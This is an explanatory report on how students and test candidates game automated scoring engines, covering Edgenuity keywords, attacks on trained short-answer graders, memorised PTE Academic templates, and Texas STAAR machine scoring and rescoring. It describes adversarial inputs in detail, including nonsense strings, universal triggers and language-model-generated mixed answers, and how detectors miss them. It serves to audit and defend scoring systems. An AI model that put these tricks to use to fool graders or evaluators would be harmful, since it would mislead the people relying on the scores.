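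The only evidence about keyword scoring after 2020 is weak. In November 2022, a user complained on the consumer website SmartCustomer, under *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions?* (2019), that Edgenuity still relied on keywords and could take marks off acceptable answers. A reply posted there in April 2020 had already explained the keyword search, five months before the story reached the news. Anyone at the company who searched for complaints could have found it.

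### Is it cheating?

Many people thought the pupils had done nothing wrong. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI-Graded Tests* (2020) compared them to a pupil who mentions puppies because the teacher likes puppies and gives extra marks for them. The reader argued that if anyone is cheating in that case, it is the teacher. The reader also thought that a pupil whose good answer fails under a secret standard has a fair complaint, but that looking up answers online probably was cheating, depending on the rules of the test.

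The argument is quite strong for Edgenuity, because the company had published the rule and the pupils followed it. A Techdirt reader objected that the marks were still wrong, since a pupil who understood the subject but used synonyms could score lower than one who guessed a few keywords. Both points can be true. Whether to punish a pupil depends on what the test's rules forbid, but using a word list to earn marks is gaming the test even if the rules allow it. If an exam board can't fairly punish word lists, it has more reason to find the ones that work before candidates do.

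### Trained models fell for it too

A model trained on marked answers can accept wording that nobody anticipated. It can also learn to give marks for certain words wherever they appear, which is much the same weakness as a keyword rule's but harder to see.

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, tested this on ten science and English questions from a public collection of school answers. They trained two engines, a neural network and a conventional statistical classifier that used answer length and short sequences of letters and words. They generated 25,000 fake answers using 25 methods, ranging from random letters to sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model. One method listed nouns related to the question, which is close to what Lazare did. Another shuffled the words of correct answers.

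An engine passed the test on a fake answer only if it gave the answer zero. The classifier gave zero to about 77% of the fakes and the neural network to only 53%. The network did better on real answers, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.77 compared with 0.67 for the classifier. An exam board choosing between them on kappa alone would have picked the network, even though it gave credit to more of the fakes.

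Fakes made from words in pupils' answers to the same question did better than fakes made from general English. Shuffled answers did especially well, with up to 60% getting at least some credit, presumably because they still contained every word of a correct answer. On one chemistry question, the classifier gave marks to more than 90% of the random strings of letters, including the one in the paper's title, largely because of the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg". These pairs probably came from words such as "constant" and "investigation", and from the abbreviation for kilogram.

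The classifier used letter sequences because they allow an engine to recognise "bambboo" as a misspelling of "bamboo", which is fair to a pupil who knows the answer but misspells it. Ding and colleagues found that removing these features, or adding fake answers to the training data, made the classifier harder to fool but often made its marks for real pupils less accurate.

Random letters test the engine more than they show what pupils do. Other researchers looked for tricks that pupils could use. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing attacked a leading short-answer grader of the time with "universal triggers", short strings that raise the mark when a pupil puts them in front of an answer. Finding a trigger takes some technical skill, but pupils only need to memorise it to use it. A companion study, *Fooling it* (Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, 2020), gave a version of the same grader to university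 students on an educational technology course and asked them to find answers that it misjudged. Later attacks by Filighera and others used carefully chosen but irrelevant words.

All these engines predate the use of large language models as graders, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current products. The attacks are still worth trying because they take little effort and an auditor can run them on any engine.

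### Training an engine on gamed answers

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means showing the engine examples of gaming, labelled as wrong, during training. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, on 71 questions from an end-of-course exam used by medical schools in the United States and Canada. Most of the team worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American testing body.

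Each question described a patient and asked something like "What is the most likely diagnosis?" The engine, called ACTA, compared a new answer with answers that humans had already marked, found the most similar one and copied its mark, provided the two were similar enough. On real answers it was excellent, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted, and 1 is perfect.)

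The researchers generated three kinds of gaming answer:

- 14,657 answers made of words copied from the description of the patient
- 573 summaries of the description, written by ChatGPT
- 584 mixed answers, which combined a correct answer with plausible wrong ones and should have scored zero under the exam's marking guidelines

One experiment trained ACTA on examples of all three kinds of gaming answers and tested it on new examples of each. The other trained it on only two kinds and tested it on the third, which is closer to real life, where candidates may invent something the developers never thought of. The table shows how many gaming answers ACTA wrongly accepted.

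| Gaming answer | No adversarial training | Trained on all three kinds | Trained only on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Mixed answer | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

On a 100-question test with one mark per question, a candidate who knew nothing and simply summarised each case would have got about 19 marks before the engine's training and about 4 after it. The mixed answer is the closest trick to keyword stuffing, and it was by far the most successful on the untrained engine. It requires the candidate to think of the right diagnosis, but not to choose it.

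The results in the last column are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. Training on other tricks helped a great deal against summaries and mixed answers, but not against copied words, where the rate was slightly higher than with no adversarial training. Combining ACTA with four other language models lowered that rate to 4.0%. In the middle column, the results for two of the tricks are based on few answers. Only 30% of the examples were kept for testing, so 4.1% of the mixed answers is about seven out of 175.

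These averages also hide differences between questions. When the researchers plotted answers to two questions, the gaming answers overlapped heavily with the correct ones for one question but were mostly separate for the other. A candidate who knew which questions were weak could do better than the averages suggest. The weaknesses also depend on the engine. In a small trial by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 1% of mixed answers but 11% of copied words.

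Honest candidates seem to have suffered little from adversarial training, since the F1 score on real answers stayed at about 0.98. But that figure is not very precise. The score before training was 0.9845, and a later score that rounds to 0.98 could be as low as 0.975, which would mean roughly 60% more errors for the same number of correctly accepted answers. An overall score also does not show whose answers the errors affect. The researchers warn that engines should not penalise legitimate ways of answering or the language of non-native speakers. An engine trained to reject lists might also reject an answer that gives two correct names for the same disease, which auditors could check.

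## Memorised templates in the Pearson Test of English

The Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic) is a two-hour computer-based test of reading, writing, listening and speaking. Pearson, which refused to let Perelman try its essay engine, launched the test in 2009. According to Pearson (2025), more than 3,500 institutions rely on it, and candidates also use their scores to apply for visas to Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Within about a decade, many candidates were giving templated responses, built from memorised sentences that fit almost any question. Pearson's researchers have published accounts of the problem and the company's attempts to stop it, which makes this the clearest case of gaming at scale in a live high-stakes test.

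### How the engines marked

The Intelligent Essay Assessor marks the writing, and another engine, now called Versant, marks the speaking. Pearson trained both on answers from more than 10,000 people who took trial versions of the test (Pearson, 2019). Human raters marked over 50,000 written answers and nearly 400,000 spoken ones.

The engine marks the content of a new essay by comparing it with those human-marked answers and grouping it with the ones it most resembles. It measures resemblance by latent semantic analysis, which turns words and passages into lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur together in a large body of text. It marks grammar, structure and other qualities in much the same way. The speech engine measures hundreds of features, such as pace, rhythm and word choice, and predicts the marks a human would give.

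In the trials, the writing engine's marks correlated with human marks at 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.87 between two human markers. For speaking, the correlation with human marks was 0.96. Like other figures from trials before launch, these don't show how the engines would mark gamed answers.

From the start, Pearson had a defence it calls the content gatekeeper, which gave zero for everything to an answer that was completely off topic, too short, unintelligible or not in English. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, published by Pearson, Hughes and Clesham (2024) say that this caught basic templates but that later ones looked relevant even to expert human raters.

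Once an answer passed the gatekeeper, the engine marked each quality separately. Pearson presented this as an advantage over human raters, who may give a smooth speaker too much credit for grammar. It also helps a candidate with a good template, because weak content doesn't lower the other marks unless the content score is zero. In the speaking task Describe Image, candidates look at a chart or picture for 25 seconds and then describe it for up to 40. The current scale in Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* allows six points for content, five for pronunciation and five for fluency. A candidate who gets only one point for content could still score up to 11 of the 16, and well-rehearsed sentences are much easier to say fluently.

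### A template with four blanks

The test draws its essay questions from a large pool, so candidates can't easily memorise an essay for each one. A template has fixed text with blanks for the topic, so a single template works for most questions. Samant and colleagues reprint an example they found online, with about 225 fixed words and four blanks. The essay task asks for 200 to 300 words, so the fixed text alone meets the length requirement.

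The template opens with "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world", followed by a statement that there are several arguments, praise for the benefits of the topic, which is left blank, and a conclusion that these benefits are too great to ignore. Its vocabulary is advanced, its linking phrases are well placed and it has only a few grammatical errors. These features presumably correlated with good English in the scoring engine's training essays, much as Hao says good language correlated with good reasoning in e-rater's. The candidate fills the blanks with words from the question, which makes the essay look relevant to software that compares vocabulary.

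Spoken templates are cruder. Hughes and Clesham reprint one that calls the picture beautiful and then repeats "I can see" before three colours and three numbers. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers in advance, whether or not they appear in the image.

Templates are a good product for coaching schools because every customer can use the same text, whatever questions they get. Demand was also strong. In Pearson-funded research, Knoch and colleagues (2020) found that Australia's strict language requirements for permanent residency encouraged candidates to try any strategy they thought would work, whether or not it improved their English.

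It is unclear how many marks the templates gained, and neither Pearson paper gives a figure. Samant and colleagues attribute their spread to early successes, but Hughes and Clesham say the answers about colours and numbers did not score especially well. Coaching schools also sold wrong advice, so sales of a trick are poor evidence that it works. Some candidates put on a British accent or spoke like robots because a coach had told them that the engine gave higher marks for it.

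### Automatic zeros from 2022

In 2022, after more than five years of research, Pearson added automatic template detection to the essay task and two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture. Hughes and Clesham describe how the company built it.

The researchers began by listing known templates. For essays, they used software to extract passages that recurred across a large number of candidates' answers. They then removed ordinary linking phrases and traced every remaining template to a test-preparation website or forum. For speaking, they built the list from answers that people had labelled as gamed. They also checked whether particular templates appeared only in answers to particular questions, which would have suggested that the questions had leaked, but the same templates appeared across many questions.

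Pearson then trained models to predict whether a human rater would call an answer gamed, using four kinds of measurement:

- how similar the answer is to known templates
- how densely template text fills it
- how much original content it contains
- how coherent it is

A simple count of matching words would treat two essays with 100 words of template the same, even if one candidate had added 150 original words and the other 20. The model combines the measurements into a gaming score from 0 to 1. Any answer above a set threshold got a mark of zero, with no human check. (ETS, by contrast, sends essays flagged by its nonsense detector to a human.)

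Before launch, Pearson tested the essay detector on 2,000 randomly chosen essays. Two human raters judged each one without seeing its gaming score, and they agreed on 1,530. In 16 of these, both raters found no gaming but the detector did. Hughes and Clesham report this as a false positive rate of 1.04%.

The false-alarm rate for honest candidates must have been higher, because the 1,530 essays include some that both humans judged to be gamed, which cannot be false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many essays the humans cleared. It also leaves out the 470 essays they disagreed on, which probably include many by candidates who mixed stock phrases with their own writing.

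Pearson then reviewed the 16 essays and decided that the detector had been right every time, because each contained a lot of text from known templates. That is plausible, since a rater who has never seen a template can easily miss it. But under Pearson's rules, human raters should penalise an answer only if a significant part of it is memorised and the rest neither adequately addresses the question nor shows a good-faith attempt to answer it. Pearson's reason for overruling the raters addresses only the first condition.

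In the speaking test, the raters agreed on 823 of the 1,000 answers, and the detector raised no false alarms among those 823. The paper doesn't report how many gamed answers the detector missed in either test.

### Human markers from 2024

Pearson had set the threshold high to avoid punishing honest candidates, so answers with a moderate amount of template text still got through. The company therefore brought in human markers for the two speaking tasks in November 2024. Pearson called this "a minor enhancement to the scoring process" in a webinar advertisement for teachers, *How to teach Describe Image and Retell Lecture question types* (2024). Until then, humans had marked only unusual answers that the engine could not score reliably.

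The table shows how the treatment of templates changed.

| Date | Change | Who decides whether a template gets zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Launch, with the content gatekeeper | Engine |
| 2022 | Template detection for essays, Describe Image and Retell Lecture | Engine |
| November 2024 | Humans also mark content in Describe Image and Retell Lecture | Humans for those two tasks, engine for essays |
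| 7 August 2025 | Humans also mark content in five more tasks, including essays | Humans for all seven tasks |

Under the 2024 design, the human marker sees the answer with one of three labels from the detector: significant evidence of gaming, some evidence, or little to none. If the human and the machine give different marks for content, a senior human decides.

The labels help human markers, who cannot keep up with every template in circulation. But they could also sway the markers' judgement, the risk Williamson describes when humans see a machine's mark first. Pearson's trial could not test for this because its markers did not see the labels. It compared speaking scores for 998 people with and without human marking and found a correlation of 0.95. Pearson also planned to train the detector on the human markers' decisions. If the labels influence those decisions, the detector will partly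 learn from its own output.

In August 2025 Pearson added two speaking tasks, Respond to a Situation and Summarize Group Discussion, and extended human marking. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says that a human and the engine now both mark content in seven of the 22 question types. In essays, humans also review structure and range of language. The engine alone still marks pronunciation and fluency, which Pearson says protects candidates from prejudice about accents. The page says that a human marker "will only see your response", but this is meant to reassure candidates that markers won't know their name or appearance, so it is unclear whether markers still see the detector's label.

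### Why a yes-or-no label failed

Samant and colleagues describe Pearson's essay detector, or a version of it, in more technical detail. They also show that even humans found it hard to agree on what counts as a template.

In one exercise, two raters labelled each of 4,000 essays as templated or not. They agreed on 77% of the essays, compared with 59% expected by chance, giving a kappa of only 0.446. Some candidates had started from a template and then written a lot of their own, and raters differed on how much original writing made an essay no longer templated. Raters also tended to label the first essay they saw from a template as not templated, because they recognised the template only after reading nearly identical sentences in several essays.

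The first reading found templating in 71% of these essays. The paper doesn't say how Pearson chose them, so the figure may not represent ordinary candidates.

For the detector, experts instead labelled 319 essays as having little or no templating, some, or a significant amount. The researchers say agreement was strongest at the two extremes, but they can't give a figure because Pearson's data retention policy led to the loss of the original data. The argument for three labels is sensible, though the paper has no measurements showing that they worked better than two.

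The software slides a window along the essay and looks for short runs of words that match a known template or the question, allowing for small changes. It breaks templates into pieces first, so that it can recognise an essay stitched together from several. It then calculates six measurements, which are the number and percentage of words that match no template, that do not come from the question, and that meet both conditions. A random forest, the same kind of model as ETS's BABEL detector, decides from these whether the essay is heavily templated. (Coherence, one of the four measures that Hughes and Clesham list, is not among the six.)

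The researchers decided against fine-tuning a language model such as BERT because it might simply learn the templates in its training essays. Their design lets Pearson add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

They trained the detector on 213 essays and tested it on the other 106:

| Experts' label | Detector: heavily templated | Detector: not heavily templated |
|---|---|---|
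| Significant templating | 32 | 23 |
| Some, little or none | 0 | 51 |

Every essay the detector flagged was heavily templated, but it missed 42% of the heavily templated essays. Some of those it missed contained less template text than the ones it caught, and others used templates that were not on the list. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but only 51 essays were not heavily templated, and a detector that wrongly flagged one such essay in 20 would still have a 7% chance of flagging none of them. In the training set, the detector wrongly flagged four of 103 such essays, and all four contained some template text.

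### New templates after every update

After Pearson released the first version of this detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. The researchers looked at recent essays and social media and found that many candidates had switched to new templates rather than giving up templates altogether. Influencers were telling their followers that the algorithm had changed. Each new version of the detector caught more essays at first, but the rate fell again as candidates changed templates.

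Pearson would therefore have learned little from a single audit before launch about how well its detector would work a few months later. The company now monitors websites and social media and searches large samples of answers for new repeated passages.

That search works only if several candidates use the same template or someone posts it online. According to the tutor's blog, TOEFL Resources, some students pay high fees for a personal template that no one else will use. A list of known templates could easily miss it. The detector may then catch free templates but miss expensive ones, giving richer families the same advantage that worried Dana Simmons.

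Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't get a high score, and that they must write about the actual question in correct English. If candidates follow that advice, the detector has improved how they prepare, even if they still memorise an introduction.

Outsiders can't check how large any of these effects were, because Pearson removed the percentages and dates from its published graph to protect proprietary information. Martin (2026), in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*, reports that speakers at a Pearson event that November told universities to expect openness about how a test uses AI. Publishing detection rates would be a good first step.

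### Honest candidates who use stock phrases

Teachers rightly tell students to learn phrases such as "in conclusion" and "on the contrary". Hughes and Clesham agree that an essay with none of them would be worse. They also avoid the word "cheating", because many candidates are only following a coach's advice. It is difficult to decide when useful phrases become a template. A candidate with limited English may depend on memorised phrases more than a fluent one does, without meaning to deceive anyone.

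Samant and colleagues' measurements could make this worse because they don't count words taken from the question as original. Many students learn to begin an essay by restating the question. An honest candidate who does that and then uses several stock phrases could appear to have written very little original text.

A mistaken zero on the essay could lose a candidate a university place. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, each test has only one essay, which accounts for about 31% of the Writing score and 7% of the overall score. Universities can set a minimum for Writing alone. Describe Image also accounts for about 31% of the Speaking score, but each test has five or six images, so one mistaken zero there lowers the score much less. However, a candidate who uses the same memorised opening for every image could lose marks on all of them.

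Candidates can ask for a rescore, in which two humans mark every extended answer again and a third settles any disagreement. This is a safeguard, but it covers the whole test, so a candidate whose essay was marked too low may lose marks elsewhere. The result is final. Pearson doesn't explain the marks for individual questions, so a candidate may never learn that a flag lowered their score, or which phrases to avoid next time.

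The risk to honest students was greatest between 2022 and August 2025, when the detector could give an essay zero without a human reading it. Hughes and Clesham say that the system must not disadvantage particular candidates, but they report no false alarm rates by country or first language. Since templates circulate through particular websites and coaching schools, honest students who learned from the same materials may be at more risk than others.

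Pearson still has good reason to penalise templates. A student admitted on a memorised essay may struggle at university, and Pearson's score guide warns candidates that an answer scores zero if memorised material keeps it from properly addressing the question.

### What the other English tests publish

Samant and colleagues knew of no earlier publication on detecting templated responses in English tests, though they cite a 2024 study of formulaic language in TOEFL speaking answers. ETS has published more about nonsense essays than about templates, but its BABEL study checked for false alarms on far more live essays than either Pearson paper reports. The Duolingo English Test limits the influence of language-model scores, which reduces the damage from a successful trick but doesn't show how many candidates use one.

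### Did governments require these checks?

Australia was already accepting PTE scores for permanent residency by 2020, two years before the detector existed, so it cannot have required the detector then. Hughes and Clesham mention no government requirement and present the work as Pearson's own initiative. It is unclear whether Australia, New Zealand or the United Kingdom has since asked for evidence about gaming of the test.

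In England, PTE Academic is also a regulated qualification, according to Pearson's *UK regulation status of PTE tests*. Ofqual has fined providers of English tests, but for other failures. Ofqual's notice *Pearson* (2025) announced a £750,000 fine for the company's slow response to malpractice in an online version of the test, which Pearson has since withdrawn. The PIE News reports that other people had sat the test for some candidates, and that Pearson revoked nearly 10,000 results.

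Cambridge English received a larger fine, of £875,000, over a rival test, the International English Language Testing System (IELTS). Software had wrongly marked listening and reading answers from 2023 to 2025, affecting more than 60,000 candidates. Ofqual says that Cambridge English did not detect the errors until September 2025. An auditor who planted answers with known marks might have found the fault much sooner, even though nobody had tricked the software.

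The British government now plans its own English test for visas. The Home Office (2025) tender describes a service "underpinned by automation". PrepEx, a test-preparation site, reports that the IELTS partners withdrew from the bidding because they doubted that a fully remote test would be secure enough, and the government had not named a supplier by late November 2026. Another Home Office notice requires the supplier to run "robust anti-fraud checks" and obtain independent assurance of the test's quality and integrity. A supplier could probably meet both requirements with identity checks and an ordinary validity study, without anyone trying to trick the scoring engine.

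## Texas: machine scoring with human checks and mass rescoring

The argument about machine scoring in Texas has been almost entirely about marks that are too low, whereas Pearson's trouble was with marks that were too high. Since December 2023 the state has used hybrid scoring for the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take every year from third grade, at about age eight, into high school. Humans mark about a quarter of the written answers, and families or school districts can ask for a rescore. In spring 2026 the state received 64,489 such requests in reading alone.

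STAAR matters more to schools than to most pupils. The Texas Tribune reports that a low mark does not affect a younger pupil's grades or progress, though high school pupils commonly use a minimum STAAR score to meet a graduation requirement. For schools, the results count toward a public rating from A to F. If a school fails five years in a row, the state's education commissioner must close it or appoint managers to run the district.

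### The cost of marking by hand

Texas adopted the engine after lawmakers required at least a quarter of the test's points to come from questions that were not multiple choice, starting in the 2022–23 school year. The redesigned test had six to seven times as many constructed responses as before. Pupils gave about 15.8 million of them in 2024, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over the results. The law gives the state 21 days to return the marks.

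The Texas Education Agency, which runs the test, estimated that marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or roughly a dollar an answer. The first year's saving was smaller, at about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024, according to the Austin Chronicle. The Chronicle also reports that the number of human markers fell by almost 10,000 from about 15,000, while the Tribune reports a fall from 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. Both describe a cut of about two-thirds.

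### From a pupil's answer to a final mark

Cambium Assessment, an American testing company, runs the scoring engine. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the engine handled 9.69 million answers to 24 reading and writing questions.

Cambium trains the engine separately on each question. The agency first tries the question on pupils without counting the marks, and The Texas Tribune reports that the agency collected 3,000 answers that humans had marked twice. The engine learns to predict the human marks from measures of grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, much as e-rater does, and from other measures meant to capture meaning. Each human marker gives an essay up to three points for ideas and two for language. Cambium trains one model to predict the first marker's points and another to predict the second's, then combines the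 two predictions into a mark out of ten.

Before using the engine to score a question, the Texas Education Agency checks the engine's marks on answers that were not used to train it. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires the engine's marks to match human marks as often as two humans' marks match each other, and to have a similar spread. The limits in the spring 2024 report are slightly looser.

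| Measure | Limit for short answers | Limit for essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the human mark | No more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans | None |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | No more than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans | At least 0.70 |
| Gap between average engine and human marks | At most 0.15 standard deviations | At most 0.15 standard deviations |

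Cambium calculated these figures after removing every answer that the engine or a human had labelled odd. That makes sense for measuring ordinary marking, but it leaves out some of the answers most likely to show gaming.

During the exam season, humans mark a random sample of about 10% of answers. In 2024 Cambium used part of that sample to retrain the engine, which then marked every answer again. One tenth-grade question missed a limit on answers held back from the retraining, where the engine agreed with humans 77% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 84% of the time. All 24 questions, including this one, met the limits on the full random sample. For this question, the full sample was a less independent test because Cambium had used about a quarter of the sampled answers to build the new engine. The agency told the Chronicle that if an engine doesn't match human marks well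 enough, it pauses scoring, retrains the engine and marks the affected answers again.

The engine also estimates how likely each of its marks is to match a human's, and the answers with the lowest estimates go to human markers. These are often answers on the border between two marks. In spring 2024, humans marked 28% of all answers:

- about 10% because they were in the random sample
- about 16% because the engine's estimate was low
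- about 2% because a flag had picked them out as unusual

The human markers do not see the engine's mark, so it cannot sway them as Pearson's labels might. Two humans mark each essay, and an expert decides if their marks differ by more than one point on ideas or language. The human mark always overrides the engine's. The engine alone marks the other 72% of answers.

### What happens to odd answers

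The engine runs nine automatic checks for odd answers, which Texas calls condition codes. Only three of them send the answer to a human.

| What the engine finds | What happened in spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| A blank answer | Automatic zero |
| A refusal, such as "I don't know" | Automatic zero |
| An answer mainly in Spanish | Automatic zero |
| Too few words (eight or fewer in an essay) | Automatic zero |
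| Mostly the same text repeated | Automatic zero |
| An essay with at least 80% of its text copied from the passage or question | Automatic zero |
| Many words that do not occur in the training answers | Human marks it |
| An essay with an unusual mark, such as a good one for a very short text | Human marks it |
| An answer that the engine predicts a human would call unscorable | Human marks it |

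The Texas Education Agency's 2023 description of the process and its letter to school districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), had both said that answers with these codes went to human markers. The letter specifically included answers that were very short, repetitive or mostly copied. A few weeks later, about 10% of essays, or some 320,000, got an automatic zero that no human had checked, including nearly 16% of third graders' essays. Most of these zeros were probably fair, since eight words are too few for much of an essay, but the state's public account of them was wrong by then.

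The checks cover some known tricks, such as repeating paragraphs, which worked well against e-rater in 2001, and copying the question, which worked on Edgenuity. An essay full of BABEL's rare words might trigger the vocabulary flag. But a pupil who copied 70% of an essay and wrote the rest would stay under the limit for copying, and a memorised template in ordinary English would probably trigger no flag.

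Neither the spring 2024 report nor the agency's description of the process mentions any attempt to trick the engine. Cambium compared its scores with those of human markers on random, difficult and flagged answers, and for pupils of different sexes, ethnic groups and family incomes. All the answers came from pupils sitting the test in the usual way. The state had also studied the engine a year earlier. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools, describes the results of that study in terms of reliability, agreement and the spread of marks.

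Pupils cannot practise on the real engine, and an engine trained on a new question may not share the previous one's weaknesses. Teachers can still guess what it rewards. San Antonio Report quotes a school district's concern that the engine would favour formulaic writing and that teachers would feel pressure to teach it. The Brownsville district has added automated scoring tools to its test preparation. A teacher in Austin told the Chronicle about using AI to mark practice essays because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". None of this is cheating, but a school with a poor rating has a strong reason to find out which habits earn marks, whether or not they make pupils better writers.

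### The zeros of December 2023

Texas first used the engine on a small round of high school tests in December 2023. According to Texas AFT, a teachers' union, about eight in ten written answers on the English II test that autumn scored zero, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when humans marked every answer.

The agency said the engine was not responsible. Most pupils who take the December test are retaking it after a low score, so they would be expected to do worse than those in the spring. The marking rules had also changed. In December 2022 pupils got a zero only if they wrote nothing, but under the redesigned test they could also get one for an answer with no coherent structure or evidence.

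The second explanation has good support. Defender Network reports that 42% of third graders and 46% of fourth graders got zero on the new writing questions in spring 2023, months before the engine marked anything. The first explanation doesn't fit every district. In Lewisville, near Dallas, some pupils follow a different timetable and take the test for the first time in December. The district's superintendent also reported a "drastic increase" in zeros.

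The random sample, in which humans and the engine mark the same answers, is a better test than comparing pupils from different seasons, which cannot settle the question. In spring 2024, humans gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did in all eight grades. The largest gap was in fifth grade, where humans gave zero to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%. This is strong evidence that the engine's ordinary marking was not causing the zeros that spring, but the sample excluded automatic zeros. The evidence also comes from a later and much larger round of tests than the one that started the dispute.

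In March 2024 the agency let district officials view, by appointment, essays that had scored zero in the December round. The officials could not discuss the questions or the mark scheme, or ask for a rescore at the appointment, because the state might reuse the questions. ESC Region 13 says the pupils had gone off topic or had not answered the question.

### The districts go to court

In August 2024, five school districts sued the education commissioner, Mike Morath, to stop the state from publishing that year's school ratings. Another 28 joined them. They argued partly that the state had changed its rating rules too late, and partly that the test results were unreliable because a machine had marked the tests. A trial court blocked the ratings in September.

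The appeal court reversed that decision on 3 July 2025 and dismissed the case. The state had called members of its technical advisory committee to testify about machine scoring. Andrew Ho, a testing specialist at Harvard, said that the engine did better than a second human marker would have. James Pellegrino, a retired professor of psychology and education, said he knew of no evidence that the scoring was unreliable. Their testimony and that of other experts ran to 160 pages. The districts called experienced school administrators but no expert in testing.

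The court held that the reliability of a scoring engine is a technical matter that requires expert evidence, so the administrators' doubts did not count as evidence. One witness could not explain an eight-point fall in fifth-grade science scores, but the state's director of assessment pointed out that those pupils had been in first grade when schools closed for the pandemic.

The Fifteenth Court of Appeals was deciding whether Morath had broken the law. Texas law does not specify whether humans or machines should mark the test, but it requires an independent body to find, from empirical evidence, that a test is valid and reliable before pupils take it. The court accepted that the advisory committee was independent and had made that finding. The ruling does not mention gaming, and the provision it quotes does not require anyone to test for it.

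The districts had asked the state for data on rescores and essay marks. A dissenting judge would have let them pursue limited requests for evidence, but the majority thought the requests would require searching through millions of answers. An outside expert for the districts would therefore have had to rely mainly on statistics that the agency chose to publish.

The political argument continued after the ruling. Later that month, a bill in the Texas House proposed banning AI from marking written answers, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The engine was still marking them in spring 2026.

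### What the rescoring figures show

Humans do all rescores. Each costs $50 unless the score goes up, and the fee predates the scoring engine. The state's figures for reading come from two news reports, one by the News-Journal and the other by Menchaca (2026), *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading*.

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
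|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | About 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The growth in requests does not show that marking got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had learned from each other and from the news that requesting rescores was worthwhile. The falling share of successful requests fits that explanation, because districts that request more rescores have to include weaker cases.

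At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests, and seven pupils who had failed English passed. The Chronicle reports that 38 schools in Arlington got higher ratings in December 2025 after rescoring, some by a whole letter grade.

Even so, a success rate of 21% is not obviously high. In the 2024 random sample, two humans marking the same essay gave the same mark for ideas only 60% to 69% of the time. If the second human is equally likely to be more or less generous than the first, the second mark will be higher on about 16% to 20% of essays. A rescore can raise a mark but never lower it, so sending human-marked essays to another human would also regularly produce "corrections", even if nothing had gone wrong. Districts also choose answers that they think deserve more, which should push the rate up further.

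The third-grade results from 2025 are much harder to explain this way. Dallas sent back about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring. Scores rose on 85% of them, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of ten. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the rescored third-grade tests. The agency told another district that such differences reflected the marking scale and the general variability of marking. That reasonably explains a one-point change, but not so many large ones in a single grade. Something may have gone wrong with the third-grade essay question or its marking, and the agency could find out by having humans mark a new random sample of the essays.

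### Were the machine's marks worse?

The engine had given 58% of the scores raised in 2026, and humans had given 42%. The engine marks nearly three-quarters of all answers, so its larger share of raised scores doesn't show that it is less accurate than humans. To compare how often each kind of score was raised, we need to know how many of each kind the districts sent back.

If *s* is the share of rescored answers that the engine had marked, and about 20.6% of all requests succeeded, then

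$$\text{engine marks raised} = \frac{0.58 \times 20.6\%}{s}, \qquad \text{human marks raised} = \frac{0.42 \times 20.6\%}{1-s}$$

The table gives the results for three possible values of *s*, treating each request as one score.

| Rescored answers first marked by the engine | Engine marks raised | Human marks raised |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

Menchaca's report does not give the share of rescored answers that the engine had originally scored, so the 58% figure cannot show whether the engine or the human scorers did worse. If the engine had scored three-quarters of those answers, its marks were raised less than half as often as human marks, but if it had scored only half, its marks were raised more often.

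Knowing the share would not be enough either, because the engine passes its hardest answers to humans. In 2024, more than half of the answers marked by humans went to them because the engine's estimate was low. Two humans agreed on 79% of the short answers in this group, compared with 85% in the random sample. Human marks on the harder answers are more likely to change when someone marks them again, however careful the first marker was. A fair comparison would use only human-marked answers from the random sample and match them with engine-marked answers that had received similar marks.

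The rescoring figures do not show whether the engine scores accurately. The appeal court noted that a changed mark shows that two markers disagreed, but not which one was right. That is true of a single answer, but if careful human markers rescored thousands of randomly chosen answers and most of the changes were upwards, that would be good evidence that the first marks were too low. The rescored answers are not a random sample, however, and the rules do not allow a mark to be lowered.

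Appeals also depend on who can pay. The principal of the Dallas high school, where most pupils come from low-income families, thought parents there were unlikely to risk $50, and their district took the risk instead. At the standard fee, the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost about $2.6 million. Pupils whose districts did not want to spend the money had less chance of a correction.

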